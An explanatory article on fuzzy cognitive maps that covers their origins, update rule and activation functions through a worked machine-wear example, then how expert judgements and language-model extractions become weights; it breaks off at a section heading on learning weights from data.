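# Fuzzy cognitive maps: interpretable models built from expert knowledge and learned weights

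## What is a fuzzy cognitive map, and how does it compute?

A fuzzy cognitive map (FCM) is a diagram of causes and effects that a computer can run. Its nodes, called concepts, stand for the variables of a system, such as a patient's blood pressure or the strength of a government. Each arrow between concepts has a number that gives the direction and strength of the influence. Given a starting level for every concept, a short formula computes the levels at the next step, and is repeated until they settle or fall into some other pattern. Experts can supply the numbers on the arrows, an algorithm can fit them to data, or a modeller can combine the two. FCMs have been applied in fields including medicine, engineering, river management and defence policy.

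### From political beliefs to graded weights

Axelrod (1976) introduced cognitive maps in *Structure of Decision* as a tool for studying how political elites reason. A cognitive map shows the variables a decision maker mentioned when discussing a problem, with an arrow marked plus or minus wherever the person claimed that one affects another. The book applied the method to five areas of policy, and Axelrod's own case was the British Eastern Committee's deliberations of 1918. Because the arrows carry only signs, a map does not show which effect is larger when a policy helps trade along one chain of arrows and hurts it along another.

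Bart Kosko, an engineer, published the fuzzy version in 1986. He let each arrow carry any number between -1 and 1 instead of only a plus or minus sign, and he added a rule for running the map forward, even around loops in which an effect acts back on its own cause. According to Osoba and Kosko's *Beyond DAGs* (2019), the first published fuzzy map came from a 1982 newspaper editorial by Henry Kissinger about peace in the Middle East. Its concepts included Islamic fundamentalism, Soviet imperialism and the strength of the Lebanese government.

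### Concepts, weights and activation values

Each concept has an activation value, usually between 0 and 1, that represents its current level. In *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022), for example, a stress concept at 0 means no stress, and at 1 it means as much stress as is physically possible. Many variables have no such natural maximum, so modellers choose a best case and a worst case and rescale between them. Knight, Lloyd and Penn (2014) describe this practice in *Linear and sigmoidal fuzzy cognitive maps* for maps that stakeholders build together. Some maps use a scale from -1 to 1 instead.

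The weight w_ij describes the effect of concept i on concept j. If it is positive, a rise in i pushes j up and a fall in i pushes j down. If it is negative, j moves the opposite way. A weight of zero means there is no arrow from i to j. The larger the weight's absolute value, the stronger the effect.

A small example, with illustrative numbers, will do for most purposes. A factory machine has a workload, and a heavy workload causes wear (0.6). Wear prompts maintenance (0.5), maintenance reduces wear (-0.7), and wear raises the risk of failure (0.8). Written as a weight matrix W, with a row for each cause and a column for each effect, the map looks like this:

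| From / to | Workload | Wear | Maintenance | Failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wear | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Maintenance | 0 | -0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading along a row gives everything a concept influences, and reading down a column gives everything that influences it. Wear and maintenance form a loop. Nothing in the map acts on workload, and failure risk acts on nothing. (The order of the subscripts varies between authors. *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which uses a map to produce artificial patient records, has w_ji for the influence of concept i on concept j.)

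### What "fuzzy" means

"Fuzzy" refers to degree. In ordinary logic a machine is either worn or not, but in fuzzy logic it can be worn to degree 0.4. The arithmetic is exact, and the same starting values always give the same run. Osoba and Kosko distinguish fuzziness, which describes the degree to which an event occurs, from probability, which describes whether it occurs. A forecast of a 20% chance of light rain contains both, since the 20% is a probability and "light" is a matter of degree. Similarly, a value of 0.356 for a concept named "failure risk" marks a position on a scale from no risk to the worst the modeller has in mind, not a 35.6% chance that the machine will break down.

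A weight is not a probability either, so the 0.6 is not the chance of wear given a heavy workload. One reason Osoba and Kosko give is that probabilities cannot be negative, and the weight from maintenance to wear is -0.7. A modeller can avoid negative weights by adding an opposite for every concept, so that maintenance increases "soundness" instead of decreasing wear, but that doubles the number of concepts.

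Causal chains pose a more serious problem for reading the weights as conditional probabilities. If workload causes wear and wear causes failure risk, then workload causes failure risk, and the map multiplies the strengths along that path to get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Conditional probabilities do not in general combine this way. For a die roll, the probability of a number below four given a one is 1. But multiplying the probabilities along a path through "rolling a two" gives 0, because a roll of one is never a two. Osoba and Kosko also cite a theorem by the philosopher David Lewis, which shows that, except in trivial cases, the probability of B given A cannot be treated as the probability of the statement "if A then B".

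What the 0.6 does mean comes from the formula that uses it: a workload of 1 contributes 0.6 to the total arriving at wear.

### The update rule

Let A(t) be the list of all activation values at step t. The basic rule is

A(t+1) = f(A(t)W)

For each concept, the rule multiplies the present value of every cause by the weight on its arrow, adds up the products, and passes the sum through an activation function f, which keeps the result within the permitted range. In the example f is the clipped linear function: it leaves a sum between 0 and 1 alone, turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. For wear the rule reads

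wear at the next step = f(0.6 × workload - 0.7 × maintenance)

with both values on the right taken from the present step. Suppose the machine runs at full workload throughout. Workload stays at 1, and the other concepts start at 0.

| Step | Workload | Wear | Maintenance | Failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.300 | 0.480 |
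| 4 | 1 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.312 |

All concepts update at once, using the values from the previous step, so an influence travels one arrow per step. Wear appears at step 1. Maintenance and failure risk respond at step 2, and maintenance lowers wear at step 3, from 0.6 to 0.6 - 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39. Less wear leads to less maintenance at step 4, so wear rises again at step 5, to 0.4635.

The swings shrink, and a little algebra shows where they lead. At a fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, wear equals 0.6 - 0.7 × maintenance, and maintenance equals 0.5 × wear. Putting the second equation into the first gives

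wear = 0.6 - 0.35 × wear, so wear = 0.6 / 1.35 = 0.444

Maintenance is half of wear, or 0.222, and failure risk is 0.8 times wear, or 0.356. The run settles at these values because each trip round the loop takes two steps and multiplies the remaining error by -0.35. Wear is 0.156 too high at step 1, 0.054 too low at step 3 and 0.019 too high at step 5. By step 11 it is within 0.001 of its final value. If the product of the loop's two weights were larger than 1 in absolute value, the error would grow until clipping stopped it.

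Knight and colleagues point out that the people who build a map seldom define how much time a step represents, which makes the path to the fixed point hard to interpret. They therefore prefer to look at the fixed point alone.

Holding workload at 1 is an example of clamping, which means fixing a concept at a chosen value at every step, whatever the rule would compute for it. The example needs clamping because workload has no incoming arrow, so its sum is always 0 and the rule would reset it to f(0), which is 0. Without clamping, an initial workload of 1 would give wear of 0.6 at step 1, but workload itself would fall to 0, and every concept would be back at 0 by step 3. Some modellers get the same effect by adding an arrow of weight 1 from the concept to itself, and call such a concept a driver.

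### The choice of activation function

Without a bound, repeated multiplication and addition could make the values grow indefinitely. Four bounding functions are common, and they give different results for the machine. The last column of the table shows these results for the same four weights, again with workload fixed at 1.

| Function | Formula | Range | Wear, maintenance, failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|
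| Threshold | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | no settled value |
| Clipped linear | x, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.444, 0.222, 0.356 |
| Sigmoid (λ = 1, h = 0) | 1 / (1 + e^(-λ(x - h))) | 0 to 1 | 0.550, 0.568, 0.608 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | (e^(2x) - 1) / (e^(2x) + 1) | -1 to 1 | 0.425, 0.209, 0.327 |

In the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, λ sets the steepness and h shifts the curve sideways. The hyperbolic tangent gives values close to the clipped linear result, but the sigmoid moves wear from the highest of the three values to the lowest. Knight and colleagues met the same problem in a map of only three concepts, where a linear function, a step function and two versions of the sigmoid each produced a different ranking. They hold that only the ranking at the fixed point is meaningful in so rough a model, so they ask modellers to justify the function they pick.

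The sigmoid is nonetheless the most popular choice among practitioners, according to *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026). At its default settings, however, its value at 0 is 0.5, so a concept that is at 0 and has nothing acting on it rises to 0.5 after one step. An idle machine, with all four concepts at 0, would show wear, maintenance and failure risk of 0.5 at step 1. Felix, Nápoles and colleagues remark in *A Review on Methods and Software for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2017) that this is difficult to justify to an expert in the field.

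Researchers have also varied the rest of the formula. One common version adds each concept's own previous value to the sum. A newer one, the quasi-nonlinear rule, mixes the computed value with the concept's starting value.

### Three ways a run can end

The machine map reaches a fixed point with clipped linear activation, but with the threshold function and the same weights it enters a limit cycle, here a sequence of four states that it repeats indefinitely. Wear switches on, and then maintenance and failure risk switch on. Maintenance now outweighs workload (0.6 - 0.7 is below zero), so wear switches off. Maintenance and failure risk then switch off too, and wear returns.

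A limit cycle can be a sensible result, as in Osoba and Kosko's map of a pod of dolphins and a shark, which has five on-off concepts. The shark appears, the dolphins bunch together and flee, they tire, they rest, and the resting pod attracts a shark again. If the modeller clamps the threat on, to represent a shark that keeps chasing, the map settles into a different cycle of three states, in which the dolphins try to rest while still fleeing. In *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026) ran a 13-concept map of ischemic stroke risk and also obtained a limit cycle, in which blood pressure oscillates with diabetes. That cycle is harder to interpret clinically, since a patient's diabetes does not come and go.

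The remaining possibility is chaos, in which the values keep changing without repeating. This cannot happen with a threshold function. The machine's three free concepts are then each on or off, which gives eight possible states, so some state must recur by step 8, and the run repeats from there. Continuous functions allow infinitely many states, so repetition is not guaranteed. In practice, a program stops when the values change by less than a small tolerance or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. If it reaches the maximum, it returns the current state, which Felix and colleagues warn may be partly unreliable.

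The same map can also reach different outcomes depending on its starting state. When Adigun and colleagues made seven randomly altered copies of the stroke map, one copy had a single fixed point among its nontrivial outcomes, while another had two fixed points and a cycle of five states. The number of fixed points depends on the map's weights and the steepness of its activation function.

### Why people call these maps interpretable

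A fuzzy cognitive map is mathematically a recurrent neural network. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a function, and the outputs of one step become the inputs of the next. Concepción, Nápoles and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the Dynamic Behavior of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, note that this rule closely resembles the McCulloch-Pitts neuron, the first mathematical model of a nerve cell. But a fuzzy cognitive map has none of the hidden units through which an ordinary neural network learns to turn inputs into outputs. Those units and their connections have no names, and training adjusts them only to reduce the error. In a fuzzy cognitive map, each node is a variable that somebody chose and labelled, and each weight is a claim about two of those variables that a person can dispute.

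An engineer who thinks that -0.7 overstates the maintenance crew's effect can change that entry to -0.4 and leave the rest alone. The fixed point then moves to wear 0.5, maintenance 0.25 and failure risk 0.4, and the engineer knows which belief caused the change. In an ordinary network, the same edit would mean altering a connection whose role nobody knows. Even with readable weights, some results can be hard to trace, because the influences pass through loops and a nonlinear function many times. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* also raises this reservation.

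Using only named concepts, with no hidden units, limits what a map can fit. *Classic Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Are Not Universal Approximators* proves that the standard maps cannot approximate every input-output relation, whereas a neural network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous one. Concepción and colleagues give part of the reason. With common activation functions, the range of values that the concepts can reach shrinks from step to step, and no starting state leads outside it. Felix and colleagues infer from the absence of hidden units that maps represent systems better than ordinary networks do, which is wrong if "better" means fitting power.

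### The comparison with Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is another well-known way to turn a causal diagram with named nodes into a calculation. Its arrows stand for probabilistic dependence. For each node, the modeller specifies the probability of each possible value under every combination of its causes' values. The network can then be used to calculate the probability of any variable given evidence about the others. The diagram must be a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which means that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. The machine diagram contains such a loop, because wear leads to maintenance and maintenance leads back to wear. A modeller would have to drop one of the two arrows, or copy the variables for each time step so that today's wear affects tomorrow's maintenance.

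Osoba and Kosko's main objection to Bayesian networks is that they don't allow loops, since social systems are full of feedback. This also makes it harder to combine experts' diagrams. If one expert draws an arrow from A to B and another draws one from B to A, the merged diagram has a loop and is no longer a Bayesian network, while the average of two fuzzy cognitive maps is always another fuzzy cognitive map. They also argue that fuzzy cognitive maps are easier to compute. Exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large network, while a step of a fuzzy cognitive map takes only a matrix multiplication and a pass through f.

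These arguments come from the method's inventor and a co-author, and the one about computing time is weaker than it sounds. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many sparsely connected Bayesian networks can be solved quickly. Their probability tables can also hold information that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose wear has two causes, workload and maintenance, each either high or low. A Bayesian network needs four probabilities to describe wear, while the map needs two weights. With four probabilities, a modeller can state that maintenance reduces wear on a busy machine but increases it on an idle one, perhaps because opening the casing lets in dust. The map can't represent this because the weight from maintenance to wear has the same sign whatever the workload.

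Osoba and Kosko say that fuzzy cognitive maps give up numerical precision in exchange for feedback, speed and ease of combination. They also acknowledge that a map runs only forwards, whereas a Bayesian network can reason backwards from an observed failure to the probabilities of its causes. To find out what could have led to a given state, a modeller may have to try a wide range of starting states and see which ones lead to it.

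## How do experts' judgements become weights?

The weights in the machine map are illustrative. For a real map, modellers have to get the weights from people who know the system, but few engineers could say offhand whether maintenance affects wear with a weight of -0.7 or -0.5. Modellers therefore ask what matters, what affects what, in which direction, and roughly how strongly, then compute the weights from the answers.

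### Asking people for a map

Sarmiento (2024) reviewed 25 mapping projects, most of them on health, in nine countries. Their sessions follow a similar order. A facilitator first asks participants what influences a central issue, such as the causes of short gaps between births in northern Nigeria. A broad question about "wellbeing" suited Mayan communities in Guatemala, but it brought up so many concepts that people struggled to link them. A very narrow question can leave out causes that somebody could act on. Some facilitators started with a map of the published research and asked people to add, remove and rearrange items until it matched their experience.

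Each answer goes on a sticky note or a magnetic tile. The facilitator looks for duplicates, since two differently worded notes may name the same concept, and checks with the group before removing one. A label must also name something that can rise or fall, so "maintenance" works as a concept but "the maintenance department" does not.

Some facilitators used a standard question to identify arrows: if A increases, does B increase or decrease? The answer determines whether there is an arrow and its sign. They also asked how A leads to B, which helps avoid the common mistake of drawing a direct arrow for an effect that already runs through another concept. An engineer who knows that heavy workloads lead to breakdowns might draw an arrow from workload straight to failure risk, although the map already includes that effect through wear. Giving the new arrow a weight of 0.48, the product of the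 two weights along the existing path, would count the effect twice and raise failure risk at the fixed point from 0.356 to 0.836.

Rating the strength of each relationship is the hardest part. All 25 projects used a scale from one to five, but many Indigenous participants insisted that all the concepts were equally important. Sarmiento found that it often helped to pick out the strongest and weakest relationships first and then place the others between them. The ratings are then relative to the session, so a five in one map need not mean the same as a five in another. Where people would not rate strength, the researchers computed weights from how often a relationship appeared across the maps. In one comparison, this gave results similar to the participants' own ratings. However, a count measures how widely people hold a belief, and a cause that everybody mentions may still have a weak effect.

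### Individual and group sessions

*Creating an FCM with Participants in an Interview or Workshop Setting* (Knox, Furman and colleagues, 2024) lists four choices a modeller faces before starting. Participants can work alone or in a group, they or the facilitator can draw the map, the map can be drawn by hand or in software, and the concepts can be fixed in advance or left open. The choice between individuals and groups probably matters most for the weights, because it determines where disagreements get settled.

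Experts who work as a group settle the weights during the session. Sarmiento reports that groups stimulate ideas but that quieter members may go unheard. Most of the projects therefore used small groups, ideally of no more than five people, and held separate sessions by age and gender. Individual sessions worked better for sensitive topics and for people with busy schedules. A group map has only one number on each arrow, so unless somebody took notes, nobody can tell later whether that number was unanimous, a compromise or the opinion of the most senior person present.

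Individual maps preserve the disagreement, but the modeller has to combine maps that may use different words for the same thing. One project in Nigeria collected 77 maps from 312 people. Its facilitators kept a list of standard labels, extended it after each session, and asked the next group whether a standard label matched what they meant. Facilitators can also influence what goes into a map, and Sarmiento lists how to limit that influence as an unanswered question.

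### From words to a number

Many modellers ask experts to rate the strength of each link in words, such as "weak" or "strong", and use fuzzy logic to turn the words into a weight. *FCMpy* (Mkhitaryan, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual four steps, which the software package of the same name carries out. Suppose three engineers rate the arrow from wear to maintenance, one as "weak", one as "medium" and one as "strong".

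The modeller first gives each word a membership function, which states how well the word fits each possible weight, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). This function is usually a triangle. "Medium" fits a weight of 0.5 perfectly, and its fit falls to 0 at weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The triangles overlap, so a weight of 0.4 counts as "medium" to degree 0.6 and as "weak" to degree 0.4.

The next step, implication, takes account of how many experts chose each word. Here each word has a share of one third. Under Mamdani's rule, the modeller cuts each triangle off at the height of its share, 0.333, which leaves a flat top:

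| Rating | Start, peak and end of triangle | Share of experts | Flat top after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.083 to 0.417 |
| Medium | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| Strong | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.333 | 0.583 to 0.917 |

Aggregation then merges the three shapes into one, usually by taking the highest of them at each point. Since the flat tops overlap, the result is a single low plateau with a short slope at each end. Finally, defuzzification reduces this shape to one number, most often its centre of gravity. That is the point on the horizontal axis at which a piece of card cut to this shape would balance. To find it, the modeller multiplies the area of each part by the position of its centre, adds up the products, and divides by the total area:

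| Part of the shape | Area | Centre | Area × centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left slope, 0 to 0.083 | 0.0139 | 0.0556 | 0.0008 |
| Plateau, 0.083 to 0.917 | 0.2778 | 0.5000 | 0.1389 |
| Right slope, 0.917 to 1 | 0.0139 | 0.9444 | 0.0131 |
| Total | 0.3056 | | 0.1528 |

The weight is 0.1528 / 0.3056 = 0.5, the value in the machine map.

The plain average of the three peaks (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) is also 0.5, so the procedure adds nothing here, but it makes a difference when the answers are lopsided. If the engineer who said "medium" switches to "strong", the plain average is 0.583 but the centre of gravity is 0.558. Cutting removes the tip of a triangle, so two votes for "strong" produce only 1.6 times the area of one vote for "weak". Larsen's rule, the main alternative, shrinks each triangle in proportion instead of cutting it, and gives 0.583. In the machine map, the choice between the two rules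 moves failure risk from 0.345 to 0.341, which hardly matters for such rough judgements. The procedure also keeps weights away from the extremes. Mkhitaryan and colleagues give "very high", the strongest word available, a triangle that rises from 0.75 to a peak at 1. Its centre of gravity is 0.917, so the weight stays below 1 even if every expert chooses that word.

More seriously, the final number does not show how far the experts agreed. Three engineers who all say "medium" produce 0.5, and so do the three who chose different words. Mkhitaryan and colleagues therefore recommend computing the entropy of the answers, which is the sum of -p × log2(p) over the words, where p is the share of experts who chose each word. It is 0 if everyone chose the same word and 1.585 if three engineers chose three different ones. Reporting the entropy next to each weight shows readers which weights are compromises.

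### Combining whole maps

Experts who draw their own maps rarely choose the same concepts, so their weight matrices have different sizes. The standard remedy is to list every concept that appears in any map, then add a row and a column of zeros to each expert's matrix for every concept that expert left out. Once the matrices are the same size, the modeller takes a weighted average of each entry. The mixing weights are zero or more and add up to 1, so every average stays between -1 and 1.

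Panda and Kosko, in *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures*, give an example with three experts whose mixing weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first two experts give the arrow from concept 1 to concept 2 the full weight of 1. The third left concept 1 out, which the padding treats as a judgement of "no effect", so the combined weight is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

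This can change a map's behaviour. Suppose a second engineer's map of the machine leaves out maintenance, with weights of 0.8 from workload to wear and 0.6 from wear to failure risk. Averaging this map equally with the original halves both weights in the maintenance loop, and failure risk settles at 0.451. If the modeller instead averages each arrow only over the engineers who included both of its concepts, the loop keeps its original weights and failure risk settles at 0.363. Which method is right depends on why the second engineer left maintenance out. Zero fairly represents the engineer's opinion if they considered maintenance and thought it irrelevant, but it is a guess if maintenance never came up.

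Averaging experts' maps cannot add a concept that every expert overlooked. Panda and Kosko try to find such concepts by adding an unnamed "phantom" concept to a map and adjusting its arrows until the map's limit cycle comes close to one known from the real system. In the dolphin map, for example, removing the shark makes the pod rest forever. Real pods do not, which suggests that the map lacks a concept. The method needs a known limit cycle as a target, and nobody can interpret the phantom concept until an expert recognises what it stands for.

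The mixing weights can reflect how much the modeller trusts each expert, for example through credibility ratings or test scores. Panda and Kosko hope that with enough experts the average will approach the real system, by some form of the law of large numbers. This requires the experts' errors to be largely independent. If they all trained at the same company and share a misconception, adding more experts like them makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the shared error.

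A combined map can also include published research. Researchers in Sarmiento's group convert an odds ratio (OR), which compares the odds of an outcome with and without some factor, into a weight using the formula w = 1 - 2 / (OR + 1). An odds ratio of 1, meaning no association, becomes 0, and an odds ratio of 3 becomes 0.5. In a project on care after childbirth, they used a Bayesian model to update such weights with stakeholders' views. The formula puts odds ratios on the same scale as stakeholders' ratings, but 0.5 from an odds ratio may not represent the same strength as 0.5 from a rating of "medium".

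### When experts disagree about a sign

Averaging does most damage when experts disagree about direction. Suppose one engineer gives the arrow from maintenance to wear a weight of -0.7. Another has seen dust get in every time somebody opens the casing, and gives it 0.7. With the other weights unchanged and workload fixed at 1, the maps settle as follows:

| Map | Maintenance to wear | Wear | Failure risk |
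|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | -0.7 | 0.444 | 0.356 |
| Second engineer | 0.7 | 0.923 | 0.738 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0.600 | 0.480 |

The averaged map has no arrow from maintenance to wear, as if both engineers had agreed that maintenance doesn't affect wear, which neither of them believes. Running the two maps separately gives a range for failure risk, from 0.356 to 0.738. That range is a more honest answer to give a plant manager than the averaged map's 0.480.

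Mkhitaryan and colleagues' software can list every arrow on which experts chose opposite signs, so that the modeller can ask them why. Sometimes both signs are right. Adding a concept for dust, for example, would let the map show both the harm and the benefit of maintenance. In other cases the sign depends on the level of the cause, which no single weight can express. Sarmiento gives the example of a mother's age, where being older has a very different effect on health for a teenager than for a woman near the end of her fertile years.

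Modellers can also compare the maps without combining them. In a Ugandan project on birth spacing, traditional midwives gave maternal and child health an influence of 1.00, the maximum, while women in the community gave it 0.06. Averaging all seven groups would give 0.38 and hide this disagreement, which would matter to anyone planning a health campaign.

### Weighting experts by how much they differ

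Adigun and colleagues propose choosing the mixing weights so that an expert gets more weight the further their answer lies from the group's. The idea comes from the law of evidence, where evidence is relevant if it concerns a disputed matter and makes some fact more or less probable. On this view, an expert who repeats what the combined map already predicts adds little.

They tested the method on the seven altered copies of the stroke map, treating each copy as a synthetic expert. Every arrow in a copy had a 10% chance of changing sign and a 10% chance of disappearing. They multiplied the surviving weights by 0.95, then added random noise between -0.05 and 0.05 to the weight between every pair of concepts. Apart from the state in which everything is off, an equal-weight average of the seven maps had two fixed points and two limit cycles.

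The next step borrows the form of Bayes' theorem, which divides one hypothesis's contribution to the probability of the evidence by the total from all hypotheses. In place of probabilities, Adigun and colleagues use weight matrices:

P_k = v_k E_k E^(-1)

Here E_k is the padded matrix of expert k, v_k is that expert's mixing weight, E is the combined matrix and E^(-1) is its inverse. Multiplying by E^(-1) is the matrix version of dividing by E. They call the result a posterior-like map. If each matrix were a single number and two equally trusted experts (v_k = 0.5) gave 0.6 and 0.2, the posteriors would be each expert's share of the total, 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

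With full matrices, the shares become hard to interpret. If all the experts drew the same map and it had an inverse, each posterior-like map would contain only arrows from each concept to itself, and the causal links everyone agreed on would be lost. Many maps have no inverse. The machine map has none because nothing acts on workload. For such maps, the researchers use a substitute called the pseudo-inverse. Posterior-like maps may therefore be useful for calculation, but an expert could not check their arrows as causal claims.

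For a given query, meaning a starting state, the researchers run each posterior-like map and also the mixture of all of them. They measure the distance ε_k between expert k's final state or cycle and that of the mixture. The relevance weight is this distance as a share of the total:

r_k = ε_k / (ε_1 + ε_2 + ... + ε_7)

Finally, they average the seven original maps again, using these new weights. Because the distances depend on the query, each query gets its own combined map.

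In a query about the effect of age, the ordinary mixture settled with stroke risk switched off, while the relevance-weighted mixture entered a three-step cycle in which stroke risk never stays off. The second result is medically more sensible, but it comes from a single query. The researchers had the original stroke map and could have measured which mixture came closer to it, but they report no such comparison.

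The method also has an awkward side effect, which is that an expert who starts with more trust can end up with less influence. In one of their own runs, they gave the first expert half of the initial trust and the fifth expert a twentieth. Over four queries, the first expert's relevance weight was between 0.083 and 0.127, and the fifth's was between 0.159 and 0.180. This happens because a mixture resembles its most trusted member, and a member close to the mixture loses influence.

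In the machine map, this weighting can reverse the sign of an arrow. Suppose maintenance reduces wear, and two engineers correctly give that arrow -0.7 while a third mistakenly gives it 0.7. They agree on everything else. An equal average yields -0.233, which is too weak but has the right sign, and failure risk settles at 0.430 instead of the correct 0.356. If each engineer is instead weighted by the distance between their fixed point and that of the average, leaving out the posterior-like maps for simplicity, the mistaken engineer gets 0.675 and the other two get 0.1625 each. The arrow's combined weight becomes 0.245, so maintenance increases wear in the new map, and failure risk rises to 0.547.

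If the lone engineer were the only one to have noticed the dust, the same arithmetic would move the map towards the truth. A modeller cannot tell a discovery from a mistake by an expert's distance from the group, and needs separate evidence about each expert, such as a record of past predictions. Adigun and colleagues allow for credibility weights that would reduce an unreliable expert's influence, but they set credibility to 1 for all seven experts. In their experiment, every departure from the original map was random damage, so a large distance was more likely to indicate error than insight.

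### Maps drawn by language models

Since experts' time is expensive, researchers have begun to use large language models to draw maps from text. *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026) splits the job into three steps. The model first lists all the nouns and noun phrases in the text. It then keeps those naming things that can increase or decrease and that the text causally links to other such things. Finally, it looks for verbs connecting each pair of remaining concepts and assigns a sign and a weight based on the wording. It has to quote a passage for each arrow. For example, a sentence saying that ChatGPT's lack of citations makes it difficult to tell truth from misinformation becomes an arrow between "lack of citations" and "difficulty discerning truth". The researchers found that without such instructions, language models often confuse positive and negative effects and may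 invent arrows.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a person each drew a map from the same paragraph about AI and misinformation by Henry Kissinger and colleagues. Gemini's map had five concepts and six arrows, while the person's had four concepts and five arrows. On the four concepts the maps shared, both settled into the same two-step cycle. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it involves one paragraph and one person, and quite different weights can produce the same cycle when concepts are simply on or off.

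Two language models also differ from each other, much as experts do. Gemini drew 15 concepts from the whole article, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 drew 20. They shared only 11, so the combined map had 24. Gemini's map ran through a four-step cycle in which the use of generative AI rises and falls. The combined map alternated between "human knowledge" and "human understanding".

The quotations make it easy to check whether the text supports an arrow, but not whether the text is right. The weight reflects how forcefully the writer put the claim, which may have little to do with the size of the effect. In *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2025) measured how much gets lost in ordinary prose. They had Gemini describe an existing map of depression, with 14 concepts and 180 positive arrows, and then rebuild it from the description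 alone. Gemini recovered 178 arrows from a stilted 824-word description that covered them in detail, and 89 after rewriting that description as natural prose.

Most of the missing arrows were weak, and the researchers conclude that the method preserves strong links. But there were exceptions, such as the arrow from depression to feelings of worthlessness, which disappeared in a second test on the six most strongly linked concepts even though its weight was 0.8. Articles and reports are usually written in natural prose, so a map drawn from one probably omits many of the weaker effects its author had in mind.

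In the 89-arrow version, 27 arrows had also turned negative because the model had renamed three concepts as their opposites, such as "loss of appetite" as "appetite". The renamed map is still consistent, because loss of appetite causing fatigue with weight 0.8 is the same claim as appetite causing fatigue with weight -0.8. But if a program merges maps, treats the two labels as one concept and averages the weights, it gets 0 and deletes an arrow on which both maps agreed.

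Even how the text is cut up affects the map. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro map an essay by the political scientist Graham Allison on the risk of war between a rising power and a ruling one. They gave it the essay whole or in pieces and merged the resulting maps:

| Pieces | Concepts after merging | Arrows | Long-run outcomes | Nonzero eigenvalues |
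|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 19 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 25 | 29 | 6 | 7 |
| 16 | 28 | 42 | 2 | 7 |

The last column matters because a matrix can have nonzero eigenvalues only if the map contains a loop. Feedback, which Kosko regards as the main advantage of these maps, therefore appears clearly only when the essay is split into eight pieces. The researchers take the growing number of concepts to mean that the model captures more information from shorter pieces. But the number of long-run outcomes rises from one to six and then falls to two, which nothing in the essay explains. For comparison, Osoba and Kosko used 17 concepts when they mapped Allison's argument by hand.

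The researchers also split the essay into three overlapping pieces and asked what happens if the rising power's ambition stays unchecked. They report that seven of eight maps predicted war. However, the eight are three maps of the pieces, three posterior-like maps computed from those, and a mixture of each set, so the independent evidence is that the maps of two pieces predicted war and the third did not. The posterior-like version of the third map did predict war. The equal-weight mixture also predicted war, so a reader who saw only the mixture would not learn of the exception.

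Machine-drawn maps are hard to score because two people can word the same cause differently and both be right. For *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence*, Berijanian, Dork and colleagues (2024) collected 318 short passages on topics such as offshore wind farms and food supply. They had several people and several small language models each list the causal links in 20 of them. The people then compared the lists in pairs, leaving out their own, and the researchers ranked the lists with the Elo system used in chess. In some cases a model's list ranked above the human ones. A standard automatic score that requires exact matches had almost no correlation with the rankings from human judgements (0.016). The best new score, which accepts similar wording and gives partial credit for a link with the wrong sign, had a correlation of 0.415. Language models have improved greatly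 since then, but these results are still a reason not to judge a map by how closely it matches one person's version.

*LLM for the development of FCM* (Kafantaris, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The concepts are fixed in advance: nine aspects of a hotel stay, such as staff, value and noise, with arrows to overall satisfaction. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, scores 1,505 reviews of Greek hotels on how favourable each is about every aspect and about the stay as a whole. An algorithm then fits the weights to these scores. The map explained 79.5% of the variation in satisfaction in reviews it had not been fitted to, compared with 66.9% for a linear regression. Staff got the largest weight, 0.649.

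Noise got a weight of 0.225. Its scores measure how positively a review talks about noise, so a high value means the guest was pleased with how quiet the hotel was. "Quietness" would have been a better label, because the weight could be misread as showing that guests enjoyed noise.

There is no human-drawn map to compare with, so support for the weights depends on the quality of the scores. On 100 reviews, Anthropic's Claude agreed with Qwen's scores 90% of the time. Average predicted satisfaction also correlated with the hotels' official ratings, at 0.33 over all 107 hotels and 0.81 over the 38 with at least ten reviews. These checks matter because the fit can be good even when the scores are wrong. Kafantaris first tried a much smaller model and got good results, but a closer look at the scores showed it was inventing and mislabelling aspects.

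## How are weights learned from data, and do they keep their meaning?

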